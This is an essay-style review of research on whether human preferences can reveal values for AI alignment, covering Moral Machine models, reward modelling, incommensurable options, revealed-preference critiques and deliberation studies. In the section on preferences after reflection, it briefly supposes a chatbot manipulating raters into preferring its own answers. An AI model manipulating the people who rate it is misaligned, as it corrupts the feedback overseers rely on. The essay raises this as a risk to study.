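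People judged skipping the queue at the airport differently from skipping it at the deli or the bathroom, and the researchers took this as a sign that people sometimes judge by location alone. But the reasons for skipping also differed between locations. The deli had no equivalent of a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, for example. To test the effect of location, the researchers would have needed to use the same reasons in each place.

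### Looking inside a small network

Some researchers hope to find principles by examining a model's internal workings. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on Moral Machine data. The model is tiny by current standards, with 104,000 parameters, and it predicted 77% of choices in unseen scenarios. The researchers say it can learn general moral principles.

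The first analysis used 20,000 artificial scenarios to measure how each character's presence changes the network's decisions, controlling for the size of each group. The network was 12 percentage points more likely to save a side that included a pregnant woman, and 9 points more likely if it included a girl. It was 10 points less likely to save a side that included a criminal, 6 points less likely for an old woman and 5 points less likely for a cat.

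People's choices in the Moral Machine don't support reading these numbers as a ranking of moral worth, which would put an old woman slightly below a cat. In the preliminary paper by Agrawal and colleagues, 67% of people saved an old woman who was crossing illegally in the path of the car, even though this meant hitting a cat that was crossing legally. The transformer may predict that choice correctly, but an average effect mixes comparisons with other humans, which old women often lose, and comparisons with animals, which they usually win. A single number per character therefore hides the human-against-animal contrast that Agrawal and colleagues had to add to their model.

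Goel and colleagues then measured how strongly each layer's attention to different characters varied with biased decisions. They report that the network's bias against criminals arises mostly in the first of its two layers and its bias towards humans over animals mostly in the second. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that either layer causes the bias.

In a further test, the researchers did intervene in the network. They gave every character a weight taken from the trained network, added up the weights on each side, and searched for the neurons that encode which side has the higher total. They could read this almost perfectly from 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer. But when they switched those neurons off, the network's agreement with the weighted totals fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always choosing the more common answer gives 77.7%, so switching them off removed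 only about 8% of the network's advantage over that baseline.

Even a complete account of the calculation would describe the network's method rather than the players' reasons. The network learned one procedure that predicts the pooled choices of millions of people, many of whom may never have used anything like it.

### Starting from a list of values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem easier by naming the relevant values in advance. Its method first learns what each value means in a particular setting, from comparisons such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. It then estimates from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives to each value.

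In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice as much weight, the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

A driver cares more about efficiency than sustainability, but takes the greener highway over a more efficient city route. In this example, anyone who gives sustainability more than three eighths of the weight of efficiency would do the same, so her choice alone doesn't show that she puts sustainability first. Her choices between other pairs of routes would narrow the range of possible weights, but only if the more efficient route isn't always the greener one too. The weights also depend on the units of the scores, so "twice as important" means little until we know how the researchers measured each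 value.

The researchers tested their method on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. They acknowledge that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that ranks the options as the person would. To do this, they assume that everyone understands each value in the same way, that people add up weighted values, and that nobody wants less of any value on the list.

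These assumptions held in the simulations because the researchers built the agents that way. A real driver may avoid a road because she once had an accident there. The researchers' list for drivers contains only sustainability, comfort and efficiency, so the method would have to explain her detour by one or more of these. It might predict her routes well and still be wrong about why she takes them. The rules people use to allocate kidneys raise a similar problem, since many of them aren't weighted sums.

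### When a principle can be inferred

Inferring a principle requires cases in which the candidate principles lead to different verdicts. Take the rater who always spares the child. She may care about years of life, or she may think adults owe children special protection. Her thousands of earlier verdicts didn't change the odds between these principles, because they were equally likely under both. Suppose she now chooses between a healthy adult and a dying child, and would save the adult 88% of the time under the first principle and 12% of the time under the second. One verdict for the child then multiplies the odds in favour of special protection by about 7, and three independent verdicts for the child multiply them by about 400.

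Such cases tend to be strange, and few people have a settled view about a dying child and a runaway car. The developer should therefore ask about several different ones and repeat some of them later.

A developer also has to state the candidate principles in advance, and the right one has to be among them. If the rater actually spares whoever is least to blame for being in the road, she would spare the child in every case so far, including the one with the fatal illness. A developer who had considered only years of life and special protection would conclude, at odds of 400 to 1, that she believes in special protection. The calculation would be correct, but it can compare only the principles someone thought to include. A flexible network can help by showing that the candidates miss something, as it did with the Moral Machine data, but a person still has to suggest what is missing.

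The developer should therefore test the leading principle on new cases that differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the principle, and write down the predictions beforehand. For this rater, one case might be a choice between sparing a 14-year-old who has knowingly run across a red light and an adult who is crossing legally. If she spares the adult, that would be evidence against special protection, and blame would become a serious candidate. If she spares the teenager, the developer can have more confidence in special protection, at least for dilemmas like these. Asking for her reasons could suggest further candidates, but those would need the same testing.

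## Are preferences the right evidence about values?

A developer who tests a principle on new cases still treats the rater's choices as the evidence and the rater's values as whatever explains those choices. Some philosophers and AI researchers object that people prefer one thing to another because of what they value, so a record of preferences contains the result of someone's thinking without the reasons for it.

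Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the broadest version of this argument. Psychologists had already found that people often construct a preference while answering a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct it from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or humour. Unless we know which ones a person used, they argue, we are unlikely to predict her preferences about new options in a way she would endorse.

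### What a ranking leaves out

Mathematically, a preference only puts two options in order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this order could represent what someone would choose, what she likes more, or what she judges better all things considered. A rater may enjoy a sarcastic reply and still judge the plain one better for the nervous student who asked the question. We can't tell from her click which of these she was reporting.

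Philosophers call words like "good" and "preferable" thin, because they evaluate something without describing it. Thick words like "cruel" do both. If you call a remark cruel, you condemn it, but you also imply that it hurt someone and that the speaker wanted to hurt them or didn't care.

Applying a thick concept can take a lot of work. To judge whether an act was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a developer can treat such concepts as simple features of an answer, like its length.

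Suppose a rater prefers a gentle review of a beginner's short story to a harsh one because she thinks the harsh one is cruel. A reward model could fit her choice by learning that harshness is bad. Now suppose the beginner asks for an honest opinion before spending his savings on printing the story. The model would score a kind, false review above a harsh, accurate one. The rater may well prefer the accurate one, because she wouldn't consider it cruel to tell him a hard truth that could save him money.

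Comparisons may still be useful despite this example. A reward model starts from a language model, which has probably learned a lot about cruelty from text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate many thick concepts. Developers can also ask about a thick concept directly, as Anthropic did when it asked raters which reply was more harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers often confuse such judgements, which apply one standard, with overall preferences.

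In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that a ranking can't separate values from impulses, addiction or social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or her family may be pushing her. A ranking also doesn't show how a person's values are connected. For example, someone who values honesty because it enables trust may be happy to bluff at poker, where nobody relies on her word, while someone who values honesty for its own sake may feel uneasy about it.

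One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record what a value is, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. This could matter most when people disagree. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because abuse threatens people's dignity. Each group can answer the other's reasons, but the rankings alone omit those reasons, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

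A difference in values matters to a system's behaviour only if it changes some choice, so in principle a developer could detect the difference by asking about that choice. But there are far too many possible comparisons to ask about them all, and Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing among them already requires a theory of values. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, a developer has to know that a conflict between truth and kindness would be a good test.

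### Torn between two careers

Using a single score also assumes that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates a well-known philosophical argument against this with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to.

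Suppose someone ranks neither law nor music above the other as a career, and remains torn when law is better paid. If she had given law and music equal scores, and better-paid law scores higher than law, then better-paid law would also score higher than music. Since she is still torn, she can't have scored law and music equally. This is the small-improvement argument, and philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

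To see what a reward model would do with such a person, suppose she picks between law and music half the time each. She picks better-paid law over law 99% of the time, but over music only 52% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the following:

| First option | Second option | She picks the first | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law | Law | 99% | 82% |
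| Better-paid law | Music | 52% | 69% |
| Music | Law | 50% | 67% |

The model places music between the two legal jobs and gives her preferences that she doesn't have.

Adding a button for "I can't decide" helps only a little. Suppose the reward model is built on the assumption that a rater presses it whenever two scores are within some fixed distance of each other. She would always take an extra $1,000 for the same legal job, so each $1,000 must raise the job's score by more than that distance. But she may be unable to decide between a job in music and the legal job at any salary from $80,000 to $100,000. No single score for the music job can be within that distance of the legal job's scores at all of those salaries.

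This problem is about as old as the models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Luce is also known for the choice axiom that the Bradley-Terry model and its relatives satisfy.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some think one career is better, or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others think "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument can't distinguish real incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", which she thinks holds between Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. In her view, they can be compared, since a clearly bad sculptor is less creative than Mozart,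 but neither is more creative and they aren't equal.

The explanation matters for a reward model because it affects what a system should do. If the woman only lacks information, a system that knew more could tell her which career is better. If the careers are on a par, neither is better, and a score that puts music slightly ahead would steer her towards music for no good reason. Her choices don't show which explanation is right. They could even come from someone who ranks the careers but finds it hard to see how they compare, as in Xing's model of uneven attention.

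Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving options several scores. Suppose law scores 6 for pay and 2 for artistic life, better-paid law scores 7 and 2, and music scores 3 and 9. Better-paid law ranks above law because it is better in one respect and no worse in the other, and neither legal job ranks above music. But a rule this cautious leaves too many pairs of options unranked. It couldn't rank a well-paid orchestra job, at 8 and 8.9, above music, although almost anyone would accept so small an artistic loss for so much more money.

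They therefore divide a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values. She then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, based on the context, and leaves some options unranked. Finally, she decides. They haven't tested this model on preference data, and they warn that decisions alone may not be enough to infer the values.

They also concede that within a limited task, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, and a single score may represent the result well. For example, a rater may have no trouble weighing accuracy against brevity in answers about tax. Their objection is strongest for a general assistant, which people also ask about marriage, religion and where to live.

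### Commitment and belief

Economists debated what choices reveal long before choices were used to train chatbots. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, because you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't affect how you feel, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, you act from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices don't reliably show what makes their lives go well.

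Sen thought that one ranking of options couldn't represent a person's interests, moral views and choices all at once, and proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about his essay, gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes she preferred vegetarian food, and may order it for that reason. A record of her orders would suggest that she doesn't like lamb.

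Chatbot raters usually judge replies to other people's questions, so their own welfare is seldom at stake. They may therefore choose out of commitment more often than shoppers do. That is useful to a developer who wants to know how a chatbot should treat people, but it is a problem if the developer reads the score as a measure of how much each user benefits. Sen left open how common commitment is, and said that finding out would take introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

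In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the idea of revealed preference. A choice depends on both what a person believes and what she wants, so nobody can infer either from the choice without assuming something about the other. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Lukas Beck (2024) repeats an example about Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes from this that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make poor predictions about what she eats next.

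Raters can be wrong about which reply is correct. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, and her score for a reply is the value she puts on accuracy times her confidence that the reply is correct. Her choices imply that she scores reply A 2 points above reply B. She may value accuracy at 4 points and be 90% sure of A and 40% sure of B, or she may value it at 20 points and be 50% sure of A and 40% sure of B. If A is in fact wrong and B is right, then by her own values B should score higher, by 4 points in the first case and 20 in the second. The reward model scores A 2 points higher in both cases.

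This ambiguity is easier to reduce than many others, because the developer can ask the rater how confident she is in each reply. It would also help to have her compare replies whose accuracy she has already checked, since she is less likely to hold false beliefs about them.

### In defence of preferences

Most alignment researchers have assumed, without arguing for it, that preferences can represent values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that treated value alignment as a central topic. Of these papers, 79% didn't define values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them.

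The second figure partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four well-known works, including those by Christiano, Ouyang and Bai and their colleagues, and collected papers that cited them. Since all four are about training on human preferences or closely tied to it, papers that cite them are more likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues also classified 66% of the papers' accounts of values as thin and 3% as thick, but pairs of readers agreed on this question only 53% of the time, which gave a score of 0.07 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If researchers who favour thick accounts can't agree on which papers contain one, developers will struggle to use the distinction.

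Preferences also have a principled defence. Some economists and philosophers say that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. Beck reports their claims that this theory applies however people make decisions and doesn't depend on disputed psychology. A developer could similarly argue that a reward model has to pick good replies, and can do so even if no rater has a numerical score in mind.

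Beck replies that we can ignore the details of how people think without ignoring their minds. We could treat a preference as whatever state plays a certain role, such as combining with beliefs to cause choices. He also argues that predicting new choices from preferences requires getting beliefs right, as the wasabi example shows. This objection applies to reward models, because developers use them to score replies nobody has judged. The defence is therefore most convincing where raters are well informed and the new replies resemble the ones they rated.

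Another argument for comparisons is that the alternatives may be worse. Comparisons are quick, and raters give stable answers when one option is clearly better. Raters' explanations of their choices are less trustworthy. Wu's raters defended choices they had never made, although Morris and colleagues found that people can often describe how they generally choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that even if reasons don't cause our actions, they can justify them, and that an AI system should act on what is justified. On this view, a developer deciding how a system should act needs to know which reasons a rater would accept on reflection, even if the rater first thought of them after clicking. Past clicks may still be better evidence than anything the rater says if the goal is only to predict the next click.

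### Preferences after reflection

Many of these objections concern hasty or badly informed preferences, so one response is to use better ones. Philosophers and economists describe "idealised" preferences, which a person would have after careful reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Sam wouldn't choose the wasabi if she knew what it was. A rater who had checked the law wouldn't need to judge legal answers by their length.

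Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people also have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may notice racist instincts in herself and wish she didn't have them. A model that learns only from her quick reactions would pick up those instincts without learning that she doesn't want them.

But someone has to decide which conditions are ideal, and Franklin and colleagues argue that this choice is itself a preference about preferences. Many people trust what they think after a calm night's sleep, but others feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that we can't say which information is relevant or which pressures are illegitimate without the thick values that idealised preferences were supposed to replace.

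Reflection is still useful despite this objection. A developer can know that a rater should understand which of two medical answers is correct without having a complete theory of ideal conditions. The objection is stronger when people disagree about the conditions themselves. One person may want to discuss a moral question with her priest before answering, and another may regard such a discussion as pressure. The developer could let each rater choose her own conditions, but she might make that choice as hastily as any other. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong preference.

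How a preference changes also matters. Franklin and colleagues distinguish learning something from being manipulated, even if both lead to the same view. Manipulation is a particular risk when a chatbot helps raters reflect, because it might talk them into preferring its own answers. Reflection also won't settle some questions, however long it goes on, and someone who has thought for years about choosing between law and music may still be torn.

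### Asking for more than a verdict

The most direct way to learn why raters prefer a reply is to ask them. HelpSteer2-Preference includes raters' written justifications for each preference, published to make the data easier to interpret. But the stated reasons may not have produced the choices. A developer could test this by changing whatever a rater mentioned. If she says she chose a reply for its clear example, the developer could show her, or similar raters, the same pair without the example. If they still choose that reply just as often, the example probably wasn't the reason.

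Deliberation gives raters a chance to hear other people's reasons before they settle on an answer. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. Participants then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The results don't show how much of this movement came from good reasons rather than a wish to agree. They also concern group statements on politics, so they don't show whether deliberation would improve ratings of chatbot answers.

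Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect values directly in 2024. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. It turned each person's answers into a short description of what they thought was worth paying attention to in that situation. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", with arrows pointing towards the values that people considered wiser.

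About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. These are good results for a process that needs people's acceptance. But approving a description of your values is different from acting on them, and Wu's raters also approved of things they hadn't said. The study didn't train a model on the graph, so it couldn't show that the values led to better behaviour. The graph also relies on comparisons, but people compare values in a particular situation rather than replies. This is close to Sen's ranking of rankings.

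Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues also introduced in 2024, works in the opposite direction, starting with ordinary comparisons and using a language model to suggest principles that might explain them. It then groups similar principles, tests which ones help predict the choices, and keeps a short list. The researchers judged a list by how well another language model could use it to reconstruct the original choices. They tested the method on artificial data with known principles and on human data from several sources, including Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

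The researchers could compare the list with the rules that had generated the choices in the artificial data, but with human data they could measure only how well it reproduced the choices. A different list might reproduce them equally well without matching the raters' reasons. The method may still be a useful check on preference data. If it shows that raters favour longer answers, for instance, the developer can ask them whether they stand by that preference.

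Edelman and colleagues would still object that a list of principles is just text, and that someone has to interpret words like "respectful". One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. The thick models they propose are supposed to prevent such mistakes by recording what a rule is for, but they describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

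A fair test would have raters state their values before they rate anything, then compare how well those statements and the raters' past choices predict new judgements. In the closest result, from PluriHarms, past judgements predicted better than summaries of raters' values. But PluriHarms based those summaries on the ratings, so they couldn't add anything a rater knew about herself but hadn't shown in her ratings.
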